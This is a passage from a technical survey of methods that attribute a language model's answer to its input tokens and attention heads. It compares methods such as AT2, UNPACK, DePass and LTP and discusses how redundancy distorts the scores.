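$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

This is similar to attention rollout, except that the paths run through generated sentences instead of layers. Suppose a model writes one reasoning step and then an answer. The step depends on the first prompt sentence with weight 0.9 and on the second with weight 0.1. The answer depends on the first prompt sentence with weight 0.1, on the second with weight 0.2 and on the step with weight 0.7. The second prompt sentence has twice as much direct influence on the answer as the first, but including the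 path through the step gives the first a total of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and the second a total of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27.

Walker and Ewetz tested this with five scoring methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They deleted prompt sentences, starting with the most relevant, and measured the area under the curve. On school mathematics problems, CAGE improved on direct scoring in all 40 comparisons, by 16% on average. With Llama 3 8B, it reduced the area for a simple sentence-replacement method from 0.285 to 0.221. On long question-answering prompts and a task of repeating facts from a list, it improved on direct scoring in all 40 comparisons with the two 8-billion-parameter models, by 11% on average. Gains were often smaller with integrated gradients.

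The paper's headline figure, an average gain of 40%, comes from a different measure. Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into the mathematics problems and counted how many of the original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. This measure assumes that the model relies about equally on every original sentence, which may not be true. The deletion results don't depend on that assumption, so they are better evidence that the scores are faithful.

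CAGE sets negative scores to zero, so if a prompt sentence makes a reasoning step less likely, CAGE records no influence through that step. It can therefore trace only influences that made the model's answer more likely. But Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the results worse, since values of both signs can cancel or grow as they pass along the paths.

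## Methods that connect head scores to token scores

Averaging attention across heads gives every head the same weight in the token scores. A name mover's attention to "Mary" counts no more than the attention of a head that always attends to the previous token. In an example from *RCStat* (2025), one well-chosen head in layer 15 of a language model attended to the correct number in the text, while the average over all heads in that layer also highlighted several unrelated tokens. Knowing which heads to rely on should therefore improve token scores.

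One method is to delete many tokens and learn which heads' attention predicted the effects of deleting them. Another is to start from a single output and pass credit for it back through the heads to the tokens. Both methods score each head and each token, but their head scores have different meanings, and neither kind of head score measures the effect of removing the head.

### Learning how far to rely on each head

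AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, is the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. It gives each head one coefficient. The score of a source $s_i$, which can be a token or a sentence, is the weighted sum of the heads' attention to it:

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar{a}_{\ell h}(s_i), \qquad \bar{a}_{\ell h}(s_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|Y|}\;\sum_{t \in s_i} a^{\ell h}_{jt}$$

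Here $a^{\ell h}_{jt}$ is the attention that head *h* in layer *ℓ* gives to input token *t* while the model generates token *j* of the response *Y*. The second formula sums this attention over the tokens in the source and averages it over the response. AT2 learns only the coefficients θ, one per head, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 of them.

Suppose a model has two heads and the context has two sentences, A and B. Head 1 gives A 0.6 of its attention and B 0.1, and head 2 gives A 0.1 and B 0.7. With a coefficient of 0.5 for each head, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.40. If deleting A changes the response much more than deleting B, coefficients of 0.9 for head 1 and 0.1 for head 2 fit better, because A then scores 0.55 and B scores 0.16.

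The training works like this:

1. Take 2,000 example prompts and the model's responses to them.
2. For each example, make 32 random deletions, keeping each token with probability one half. AT2 deletes a token by preventing all heads from attending to it.
3. Measure the log-odds of the original response after each deletion.
4. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain, and adjust the coefficients to raise the correlation between predictions and measurements.

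Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite, the earlier method, fits a separate surrogate to every response and needs at least 32 passes each time, so AT2 uses fewer passes overall after about 2,000 responses. Once trained, AT2 needs only the attention weights to score a response. Even if the software has to recompute them, scoring takes less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass.

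Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of summaries and questions about documents. They also used it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, to find which parts of the model's written reasoning led to its final response. They scored each method by the top-5 drop and the LDS. AT2 beat averaged attention and gradients throughout, and did about as well as per-response surrogates fitted to many deletions. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly.

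In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of a football match and listed the distances of a kicker's three field goals. Averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 and a surrogate fitted to 256 deletions both gave higher scores to tokens related to the field goals.

The coefficients worked about as well when trained on a general set of instructions as when trained on the task itself, and coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for sentences. In a question-answering task with many distracting passages, keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the model's answers more than selecting passages by averaged attention or by a surrogate fitted to 32 deletions. However, AT2 had been trained on that dataset, which somewhat favours it in this comparison.

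### What a head's coefficient means

A high coefficient means that the head's attention helps predict which tokens the response depends on, not that the response depends on the head. Every training run hides tokens from all heads at once, and no run removes or changes an individual head, so the data don't directly measure what any one head does.

In the name task, a head's AT2 coefficient could differ greatly from its effect on the answer. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to the correct name and lower its logit. Their attention is a good sign that the name matters, so AT2 could reasonably give them high coefficients, even though removing them would make the model favour the correct name more strongly.

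An important head can also get a low coefficient. AT2 uses only attention from the positions where the model generates the response, so it leaves out the attention that matters for duplicate-token heads, which occurs earlier, at the second "John". And if two heads always attend to the same tokens, the predictions depend only on the sum of their coefficients, so coefficients of 1 and 0 fit the data as well as 0.5 and 0.5.

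The size of a coefficient doesn't correspond to any particular change in the output, because the training maximises a correlation, which stays the same if all the coefficients double.

Experiments that change heads directly confirm that a head's attention can be informative without being causally important. Maka and colleagues studied heads that attend strongly to a relevant word in EuroLLM 1.7B, a language model that can translate. Head 9 in layer 14, for example, attends from an ambiguous pronoun in the translation to the matching pronoun in the source text. When they forced this attention to values from 0.01 to 0.99, accuracy stayed within the margin of error of the unmodified model. They suspect that other heads attending to the same words compensate for the change.

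*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found something similar in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. The study ranked 324 heads by how well their attention matched known links between genes, then tested how well the model predicted the effects of disturbing a gene, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Replacing the attention of the five best-matching heads with uniform attention left the score at 0.704, whereas removing 20 random heads lowered it slightly, to 0.697.

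Neither study used AT2's coefficients, so some of the heads with the highest coefficients may well be important. The obvious test is to ablate those heads and compare the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends controls of this kind. It also points out that zeroing part of the attention layer's final output is a programming error that would invalidate the test. This doesn't remove one head, because the output matrix has already mixed all the heads together.

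A method can instead learn its head scores from changes to the heads. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, do this by replacing parts of the computation with their values on a different prompt. At each training step they pick a random number *k* and convert the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that sum to *k*. A head with score $s_h$ then outputs

$$\alpha_h\,\text{head}_h + (1-\alpha_h)\,\text{head}_h(x_{\text{corr}}), \qquad \alpha_h = \sigma(s_h + c_k)$$

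where σ is the logistic function and the constant $c_k$ makes the masks add up to *k*. Training raises the scores of heads whose own output helps preserve the answer. Because *k* varies, the result is a single ranking that works for small and large sets of heads.

Arora and colleagues also apply the method to individual heads at individual token positions. On the official leaderboard of the MIB benchmark, their edge-level version averages 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is this high partly because the training objective maximises the logit difference. The selected circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, so they aren't a faithful copy of it.

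### Passing credit from the answer to the tokens

AT2 learns from many examples which heads to rely on. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, use a single forward pass on one prompt, with no training. They argue that existing scores for tokens and components cannot be compared because the methods measure different quantities. A relevance-propagation score for the word "Mary" depends on the propagation rules, while a name mover's projection onto the logits depends on different assumptions, so comparing a 3 from one with a 2 from the other is meaningless.

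Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interventions avoid this problem, because a change in the output means the same thing whichever part caused it. But patching needs a suitable second prompt, and some tasks have none. Their method, UNPACK, therefore defines a quantity called credit that passes through the components to the tokens.

UNPACK relies on two properties of transformers. First, the residual stream is a sum, so each component's input splits exactly into what earlier components wrote, apart from normalisation. Second, attention heads and MLPs have the same basic form, $\phi(S)\,U$, where the function φ transforms the scores *S* and the results weight the vectors *U*. In a head, the scores are the query-key products, φ is the softmax, and the vectors are the values at each position. In an MLP, the scores are the inputs to the neurons, φ is the activation function, and the vectors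 are what the neurons write.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give each component that writes at the last position a credit equal to its projection onto the answer's logit, as in the row sums of the grid.
2. Divide a head's credit among the positions it attends to, in proportion to how much each contributed:

$$I_s = I\,\frac{a_s\,(u_s \cdot d)}{\sum_r a_r\,(u_r \cdot d)}$$

3. Divide each position's share equally among the head's query, key and value, and pass each third to the earlier components that supplied it. For a neuron, pass the credit to the components that activated it.
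4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

In the formula, *I* is the head's credit, $a_s$ is its attention to position *s*, and $u_s$ is the value vector at *s* after the output matrix. The vector *d* is the direction of the answer's logit at the start and the direction of the layer's output in deeper steps. A token's score is the total credit that reaches it, as a share of all positive credit.

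The division in step 2 becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two positions contribute +5 and −4, the sum is 1, and a credit of 1 would be split into +5 and −4. Repeated over many layers, this would produce values large enough to outweigh all the other scores. UNPACK therefore keeps the denominator at no less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, here 7.2, so the shares become +0.69 and −0.56. Without this limit, the token scores in a small test were no better than chance. However, the shares now add up to 0.14 instead of 1, so some of the original credit is lost.

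Step 3's equal split of credit among a head's query, key and value is also a choice, because nothing about a transformer implies that each should get a third. Chen and colleagues object that relevance-propagation scores depend on the propagation rules, and the same is true of UNPACK to a lesser degree. Its head and token scores share a unit that is partly a convention.

### Testing the links, routes and token scores

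Chen and colleagues tested three outputs of UNPACK separately. The best-known results, correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with the effects of ablation, are for the strength of the links between components. For each component, they summed its influence on the attention scores of all later heads and, separately, its influence on all later MLPs. Then they subtracted the component's output from the inputs of either the later attention layers or the later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text.

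They repeated this with five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within a layer, the average rank correlation between link strength and damage was 0.72 to 0.86 for links to attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for links to MLPs. These correlations are high, but Chen and colleagues calculated them from about five components per layer, chosen to cover the range of scores. Randomly chosen components would probably give lower correlations, because many of their scores would be close together.

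The correlations also don't test the credit that UNPACK passes back. Chen and colleagues calculate link strength directly from the forward pass and average it over 1,000 sentences of general text, before UNPACK passes back any credit. A strong correlation therefore shows that disconnecting components with a large influence on later layers is damaging, but not that a head with high credit for the answer "Mary" is necessary for that answer.

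The routes UNPACK traces between heads test it more closely. On 100 name-task prompts for GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues started from particular heads in the known circuit and ranked the earlier heads that received credit from them, leaving out layer 0. S-inhibition heads appeared every time among the inputs to the name movers' queries, with a median rank of 1, compared with 10 among the inputs to the keys. This matches the circuit, in which S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries. UNPACK also recovered the links from duplicate-token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads' values, and from previous-token heads to the induction heads' keys. None of these results required a second prompt.

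For token scores, Chen and colleagues zeroed token embeddings in 300 sentences and plotted two deletion curves, one removing the most relevant tokens first and the other removing the least relevant first. The score is the area between the curves.

| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 |
| CP-LRP, a variant of AttnLRP | 0.049 |
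| Random order | −0.001 |

UNPACK clearly beats AttnLRP on this test, but its lead over Information Flow Routes is negligible. Information Flow Routes, a 2024 method, also traces contributions back through the residual stream, but its scores are never negative and don't depend on which output token is being explained. The extra detail in UNPACK's credit therefore makes almost no difference to the result.

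It makes more difference in the name task. Chen and colleagues asked which tokens favour the wrong answer, "John", over "Mary". In sentences with three different names, the name in the position of the second "John" received 23.9% of the positive credit for its own prediction, because heads copy names. When that name repeated an earlier one, its share fell to 7.3%. The second "John" supplies the name and also helps to suppress it, and the two effects partly cancel. AttnLRP also detected the suppression, with the share falling from 54.5% to 2.1%, whereas Information Flow Routes can't separate copying from position. In three of the five Pythia models, the second name's credit for its own prediction was negative.

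### Contribution and causal effect

UNPACK's credit measures a component's contribution, which is its share in the computation that actually took place. Even perfectly accurate shares may not predict the causal effect of altering a component.

Suppose two earlier heads each add 5 to the score that a later head gives to "Mary", and the only competing position has a score of 0. The attention weight on "Mary" is then 0.99995, and the two earlier heads contribute equally to it. But removing either one has almost no effect, because the weight only falls to 0.993.

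Now suppose one head adds 5 and the other adds 1, and the competing score is 5.5. The weight on "Mary" is 0.62. The second head contributed only a sixth of the score for "Mary", but without it the weight falls to 0.38 and the competing position gets the larger weight. A head's causal effect depends on how close the total is to a point where the outcome changes, which the head's share of the total doesn't show.

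Chen and colleagues found a large gap of this kind at layer 0, the first layer. Its components got high credit on every prompt, with or without the task. They checked this by comparing name-task sentences with sentences that have three different names, which give the circuit no repeated name to detect. The table shows some of the heads that received credit from the S-inhibition heads, with their average shares.

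| Head | Role in the known circuit | Share, one name repeated | Share, three different names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| 5.5 | Induction | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| 1.8 | None | 6.15% | 7.71% |
| 0.11 | None | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| 0.10 | Duplicate-token | 12.09% | 9.08% |
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | 10.82% | 14.65% |

Heads 3.0 and 5.5 lose over 90% of their credit when the names are not repeated. Head 0.11 has the highest share in the table for repeated names, but its share is just as high without them. Ranking heads by credit on the name-task prompts alone would put it far above heads 3.0 and 5.5, which belong to the circuit that path patching identified. Chen and colleagues compare layer-0 components to a bias term, a constant that a network adds regardless of the input.

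They propose the change in credit between the two kinds of prompt as a sign of causal importance. The last two rows show that this sign can miss important heads. Wang and colleagues had assigned heads 0.1 and 0.10 to the circuit, but neither loses much credit without the repetition, and 0.1 gains some. These heads write at every position, so they contribute to any sentence.

Layer-0 components may still have a causal effect, since Chen and colleagues did not ablate them on the name task. In their ablations on general text, early layers were among the most damaging to disconnect from later MLPs. The effect of layer-0 components is probably the same for two similar prompts, so activation patching would miss it, while zero ablation might greatly harm the model's performance. Whether contribution and causal effect agree therefore depends on which intervention defines the effect.

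Removing the constant part of the credit needs a matched prompt, which UNPACK was meant to make unnecessary. Chen and colleagues had no matching prompts without the task for sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32, so they excluded layer 0. The components of the circuit other researchers had found then ranked near the top, at median ranks from 2 to 3.5. With layer 0 included, most of the ranks were around 10. Excluding a whole layer works when we already know the circuit, but on a new task it could hide something important.

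### Forward from the tokens, backward from the answer

Other methods produce head and token scores with the same procedure but make different choices about what to hold fixed. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the vector at each position into parts, one for each input token, and carries all the parts forward through the network together. At the start, each position's vector is assigned entirely to its own token. Attention then moves the parts between positions using the attention weights from the normal run. A token's score is the projection of its final part onto the answer's logit.

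To score heads, DePass starts in the middle of the network and gives each head in a layer its own part, with one more part for everything else. It again carries the parts through the remaining layers, so the scores include what those layers do with a head's output, which a simple projection onto the logits misses.

The MLPs need a rule for dividing a neuron's output because that output isn't a sum over its inputs. DePass keeps the neuron's actual output and divides it among the parts using a softmax over how strongly each part activated the neuron. The parts always add up to the model's real vector. But the softmax gives a share even to parts that contributed nothing. If three parts contribute 2, 0 and 0 to a neuron's input, the first gets 79% of the output and the others get about 11% each.

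DePass also keeps all attention weights fixed and passes no credit through queries and keys. A word such as the second "John", which mainly changes where heads attend, gets no credit for that effect. Scores that add up exactly can therefore still omit some kinds of influence.

Hong and colleagues nevertheless report good results on the name task. With Llama-2-13B, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the right answer's probability more than masking the top tokens from gradient and attention methods. A method can do well on this test by ranking the correct name first, even if it scores the repeated one too low. When the test instead kept only the top-ranked tokens, all the methods performed about equally. In Llama-2-7B, zeroing the heads or neurons that DePass ranked highest reduced accuracy faster than zeroing those that attribution patching ranked highest.

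They also applied the token scores to misleading prompts. They trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful internal states, traced its signal back to the input and masked the tokens most responsible. Misinformation in the prompt had cut the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on factual completions from 57.5% to 10.2%. DePass masking raised it to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that applies such a classifier to each token's own internal state. DePass did better in 10 of 12 comparisons across six models. The two exceptions were multiple-choice questions with each of the Qwen2 models.

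Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, go in the opposite direction. Their method, LTP, starts with the unembedding vector of the answer and carries it backwards through the layers. At every layer and position, this gives an *effective target* *t*, which is the direction that would raise the answer's logit from there. The score of any component or token that writes a vector *c* is

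$$S(c) = c^{T} t$$

LTP scores both heads and tokens by taking dot products with targets from the same backward pass. This resembles gradient times input, but LTP replaces the ordinary gradient rules. At each head, it sends half the target through the value and a quarter each through the query and key, so unlike DePass, it gives credit for redirecting attention. In a gated MLP, it sends half through the part that carries content and half through the part that switches that content on and off.

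A single backward pass can score any number of components. Jantsch and colleagues found that this took 129 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B on a reading-comprehension dataset, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching and 5,452 seconds for DePass.

### Why averaged attention can beat integrated gradients

Jantsch and colleagues compared token scores on three tasks: completing facts, answering questions about a paragraph and judging film reviews. They zeroed the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens and measured how much of the correct answer's probability remained, then zeroed all the others instead. The overall score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

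| Method | Facts | Questions about a paragraph | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Averaged attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

LTP comes first on every task. In the next two rows, plain averaged attention surprisingly outscores integrated gradients on all three tasks, though only barely on film reviews. Across five models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, averaged attention scored higher than integrated gradients in 10 of 11 comparisons. The exception was facts with Mistral-7B, where integrated gradients scored 28.42 and averaged attention 23.66.

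This result supports using attention weights as token scores. Serrano and Smith found the opposite in small classifiers, where gradients usually ranked tokens better. A method with firmer mathematical foundations can still rank tokens worse, perhaps because it averages gradients from unnatural inputs between a baseline and the real text.

The size of LTP's advantage over averaged attention depends on the task. To answer a question about a paragraph, the model mostly has to copy a short phrase, and heads can copy a phrase only if they attend to it. Averaged attention comes within 2.4 points of LTP on this task. The sentiment of a review is spread over many words, some of which count against the answer. Averaged attention falls far behind here because attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that "superb" and "way too short" push in opposite directions. This pattern doesn't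 always hold. On film reviews with Llama-2-7B, averaged attention scored 31.85 and LTP 26.32.

The result also doesn't show that any particular head matters. Averaged attention is AT2 with all coefficients equal, which is where AT2's training starts. The heads' combined attention can be a good guide to the important tokens even if the model would work just as well without most of the heads.

The table also shows that rankings of methods transfer poorly from one test to another. Information Flow Routes almost tied for first place in the test by Chen and colleagues, but here it does worse than a random order on two of the three tasks. Both tests set token embeddings to zero and compare the two orders, but they use different models, texts and implementations, and one or more of these differences must account for the change. DePass, which ranked first in the deletion test in its own paper, does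 worse than a random order on film reviews here.

### Head scores on the name task

For heads, Jantsch and colleagues ranked all of a model's heads and MLP neurons together, then zeroed or restored the top-ranked ones. They compared LTP with several simpler scores, including one they call attention-only, which ranks heads just by the size of their output. The table gives the overall scores on the name task.

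| Model | LTP | Attention-only | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.87 | 92.92 | 84.39 |
| Llama-2-7B | 127.16 | 90.86 | 76.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.91 | 82.45 | 32.25 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 126.85 | 76.43 | 54.06 |

Attention-only scores best on two of the four models, although the size of a head's output is unrelated to the names in the question. This may be partly because of how the test counts components. An 8-billion-parameter Llama has 1,024 heads and several hundred thousand neurons. If attention-only ranks all the heads ahead of the neurons, as its name suggests, it restores the whole attention mechanism within the first 1% of components and scores well without distinguishing between heads.

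Jantsch and colleagues give a different reason for LTP's lower score on Llama-3.1-8B. With LTP, restoring very few components brings back the right answer and raises its probability above 140% of its original value. The probability falls again when the test restores components that work against the answer, such as negative name movers, which reduces the area under the curve. Scores above 100 come from the same overshoot. Like CPR values above 1 on MIB, they are higher when the selected components exaggerate the model's preference.

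A comparison with activation patching avoids these complications. On 200 name-task prompts, Jantsch and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B with LTP and measured each head's exact effect by patching it. The two sets of scores had a linear correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among the heads with a real causal effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed. Across all heads, the rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise.

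This is the most direct evidence that credit from a single backward pass can predict the effect of changing a head. It covers one task in one model, and patching swaps in values from a matched prompt, which suits a task with a clear contrast between two names. Removing heads entirely, or removing several at once, could give different results.

Jantsch and colleagues also varied how LTP divides the target between content (what heads and neurons pass on) and control (where heads attend and which neurons switch on). On factual prompts, token scores were best when content received 50% to 70% of the target, while head and neuron scores were best when it received about 20%. The difference was similar on other tasks. Token scores for film reviews were best at 50%, and head and neuron scores on the name task were best at 30%, where the overall score was 113.53, compared with 87.74 for an equal split.

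They use the equal split for everything because it works reasonably well for both tokens and heads. But if the best division depends on which of the two we are scoring, sharing a unit of credit doesn't make the two kinds of score equally reliable. A token and a head that both score 2 have received the same amount of credit, yet changing them may have quite different effects on the answer.

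## How redundancy distorts head scores and token scores

Redundancy is one reason a head and a token with equal credit can have unequal effects. It occurs among tokens as well as heads, for example when two sentences state the same fact. How badly it distorts a score depends on the method. A model with two heads is small enough that we can work through the main methods by hand.

### Two heads that copy one token

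Suppose heads A and B both copy the same token. Their outputs are *a* and *b*, each 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is missing, and the model's output is

$$f(a, b) = \min(1,\, a + b)$$

Either head alone brings the output to its maximum. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this an OR gate and built one as a one-layer transformer with two heads. With *a* = *b* = 1, the methods give these results:

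- **Removal.** Without A, the output is min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so removing A has no effect, and the same holds for B. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.
- **Gradients.** The sum *a* + *b* is 2, well past the point where the output levels off, so the slope for each head is 0. The mask-gradient score used for pruning is therefore 0 as well, and so is the attribution patching estimate from the clean run.
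- **Restoration.** In a corrupted run without the token, both heads and the output are 0. Patching in the clean value of either head raises the output to 1. The two effects sum to 2, although the whole change is only 1.
- **Shapley values.** Head A raises the output by 1 if we add it before B and by 0 if we add it after B, which averages 1/2. B also gets 1/2.
- **Integrated gradients.** As both heads grow together from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each head gets 1/2.

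The Shapley result also follows from two properties that Eggen and colleagues list: interchangeable units get equal scores, and the scores add up to the total effect. Integrated gradients give the same scores here only because the heads are equally strong. If *b* were 0.5, the Shapley values would be 0.75 and 0.25, and integrated gradients would give 0.67 and 0.33.

If *t* is the token's strength, both heads output *t* and the model outputs min(1, 2*t*). Deleting the token lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at *t* = 1 is 0.

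Head A's gradient score of 0 correctly predicts that removing A alone changes nothing, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing both heads. The token's gradient score of 0 is wrong, because deleting that one token destroys the whole output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the requirement that a feature must get a nonzero score if changing it alone changes the prediction, and uses a one-input version of this function to show that gradients violate that requirement.

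*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a two-input version to show that removing inputs one at a time also fails. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit with its value on a reference input instead of using a slope. With a reference of 0, it gives each head a score of 1/2 in a single backward pass.

### One head that reads two copies of a fact

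In the reverse case, two tokens *s* and *t* carry the same information and a single head reads both. The head's output, which is also the model's output, is *h* = min(1, *s* + *t*). Deleting either token alone leaves the output at 1, while ablating the head lowers it to 0. The table compares the two cases, with Shapley values computed separately over heads and over tokens.

| Method | Two heads, one token: each head | Two heads, one token: the token | One head, two tokens: the head | One head, two tokens: each token |
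|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the unit alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times value, clean run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch the clean value into a corrupted run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Single removal fails for any unit that has a copy. The gradient fails for every unit before the point where the output levels off, including the token in the two-head case, which has no copy. Restoration detects every unit here but counts the same effect twice. It would also miss heads that the output needs jointly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this arrangement an AND gate. Shapley values and integrated gradients detect every unit here, but they give each copy a score of 1/2, and no removal in either model changes the output by that amount.

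When two heads read the same token, deleting that token reveals its effect because neither head can read it anymore. When one head reads two tokens that carry the same information, deleting one token doesn't reveal the effect because the head can still read the other, but ablating the head does because it blocks both copies. A single intervention avoids the problem of redundancy only if every copy of the information passes through the token or head it changes. If a prompt states a fact twice and two heads each read both statements, neither deleting one token nor ablating one head will reveal an effect.

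Softmax attention produces this kind of redundancy by itself. Suppose a head gives each of two tokens a score of 5 and the only other position a score of 0. Each token then gets an attention weight of 0.498, for a total of 0.997. If we delete one, the weight on the other rises to 0.993, so the head's output hardly changes if both tokens have the same value vector. Averaged attention and gradient times input would still give both tokens nonzero scores, the latter because the slope through the value vectors isn't zero. The zero in the table therefore applies when a later step levels off after the head has added the tokens up, not to every head that attends to the same fact twice.

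### Idle, duplicated or offset

Removing one head can have a small effect for at least three reasons. The head may be inactive on this input, it may have a duplicate, or later components may offset the loss (self-repair). *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) uses terms from the study of causality for the last two: *overdetermination*, where several causes are each sufficient, and *preemption*, where a backup would take over if the main cause failed. In both cases, any method that intervenes on one component at a time can underestimate the head's role.

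Two further experiments help distinguish the reasons. The first removes the head again while holding all other heads at their original outputs. If a loss now appears, other heads had been compensating. The second removes the head together with a suspected partner. If one head duplicates or backs up the other, the combined loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses, whereas removing an idle head adds nothing to the loss from removing the partner.

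In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) looked for idle heads in BLOOM, a family of open language models from 2022. Schallon counts a head as collapsed if it puts more than half of its attention on the first token. In four models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, 31% to 44% of the heads have collapsed. The threshold matters little, because most heads give the first token either almost none of their attention or more than 80%. The first token's vectors don't depend on later tokens, so a head that attends only to that token adds the same vector however the text continues.

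Schallon argues that these heads are dormant, not redundant, meaning they have capacity the model never used. To test this, Schallon gave the collapsed heads of the 1.7-billion-parameter model new random query, key and value weights, set their output weights to zero, and trained only those heads. The number of healthy heads rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 16.99 to 15.10 on the training text but rose from 21.45 to 28.76 on twelve other prompts. In a version trained on general web text, perplexity on unseen web text fell from 32.42 to 29.30.

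So the heads can learn something useful, at least for text like the training text. But some of the improvement may come from retraining on that text rather than from putting idle heads to use. When Schallon also reset 18 heads from another part of each layer, 14 of them healthy, training perplexity briefly fell much further, to 12.70.

The explanation for the collapse also looks doubtful. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, with a different slope for each head. Schallon attributes the collapse to the steepest slopes, but according to the paper's figures, the collapsed heads mostly have the shallowest ones. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 0.39 for the last head in a layer and 70.71 for the first.

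Schallon did not ablate the collapsed heads, and relies on pruning studies of other models to claim that removing them has little effect. A head's attention pattern isn't enough to show that the head can be removed safely. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) therefore also scores heads by their value vectors and outputs, then zeroes all the apparently inactive ones together. Joint removal is the right test because removing duplicate heads one at a time would look harmless even though removing them all would not.

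Whether a head is active can also depend on the kind of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama-2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on GitHub text, where the model's performance relies heavily on it.

Restoring a clean value detects duplicates, but corrupting one does not. Chen, Yang and colleagues used this difference to look for duplicates in GPT-2 small. They searched for important connections between components twice, once by restoring values and once by corrupting them. They assigned a connection to an OR gate if only restoring detected it, assigned it to an AND gate if only corrupting did, and classified it as additive if both did. The two searches must return the same number of connections, or additive ones will be misclassified.

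On the name task, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same function. For example, several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head and seem interchangeable. AND gates mostly joined components with different functions, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head.

A search that only corrupts connections needs to keep just one from each OR gate, and chance determines which. With one mask-learning method, 1,000-connection circuits from different random seeds differed in about 90 more connections when the search used only corruption than when it used both directions. Duplicates may also help explain why Nam and colleagues' ten fits shared so few heads on syntax tasks.

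### Repeated evidence in the prompt

Long documents often state a fact more than once. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tests how this repetition affects attribution, using 157 facts from long documents. It masks either one region that contains the fact or every region that does. If the answer stays the same when one region is masked but changes when all of them are, the model needed the fact, but masking only one region would suggest that it didn't.

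Repetition also affects which questions enter attribution benchmarks. One benchmark chooses its evidence by masking each part of a page, keeping the part whose removal hurts the answer most, and discarding ambiguous cases. Among 145 of its source questions, it retained 68% of those whose evidence appeared only once but 37% of those whose evidence was repeated. Methods tested on this benchmark therefore face fewer cases where deletion fails.

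The model's memory can act as another copy, and no change to the prompt can delete it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests how well attribution scores separate claims that came from a retrieved passage from claims the model learned in training, using AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect separation). Across six models, deleting one passage gave an AUROC of only 0.541 to 0.667, and deleting the whole context gave 0.619 to 0.751. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite scored 0.507 with 64 random deletions per claim, while deleting one passage scored 0.541.

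These figures are consistent with deletion being a good measure of dependence. If a model would give the same answer without a passage, it doesn't depend on the passage, even if it copied the answer from there. But deletion is a poor guide to where the answer came from, which someone checking a citation may want to know.

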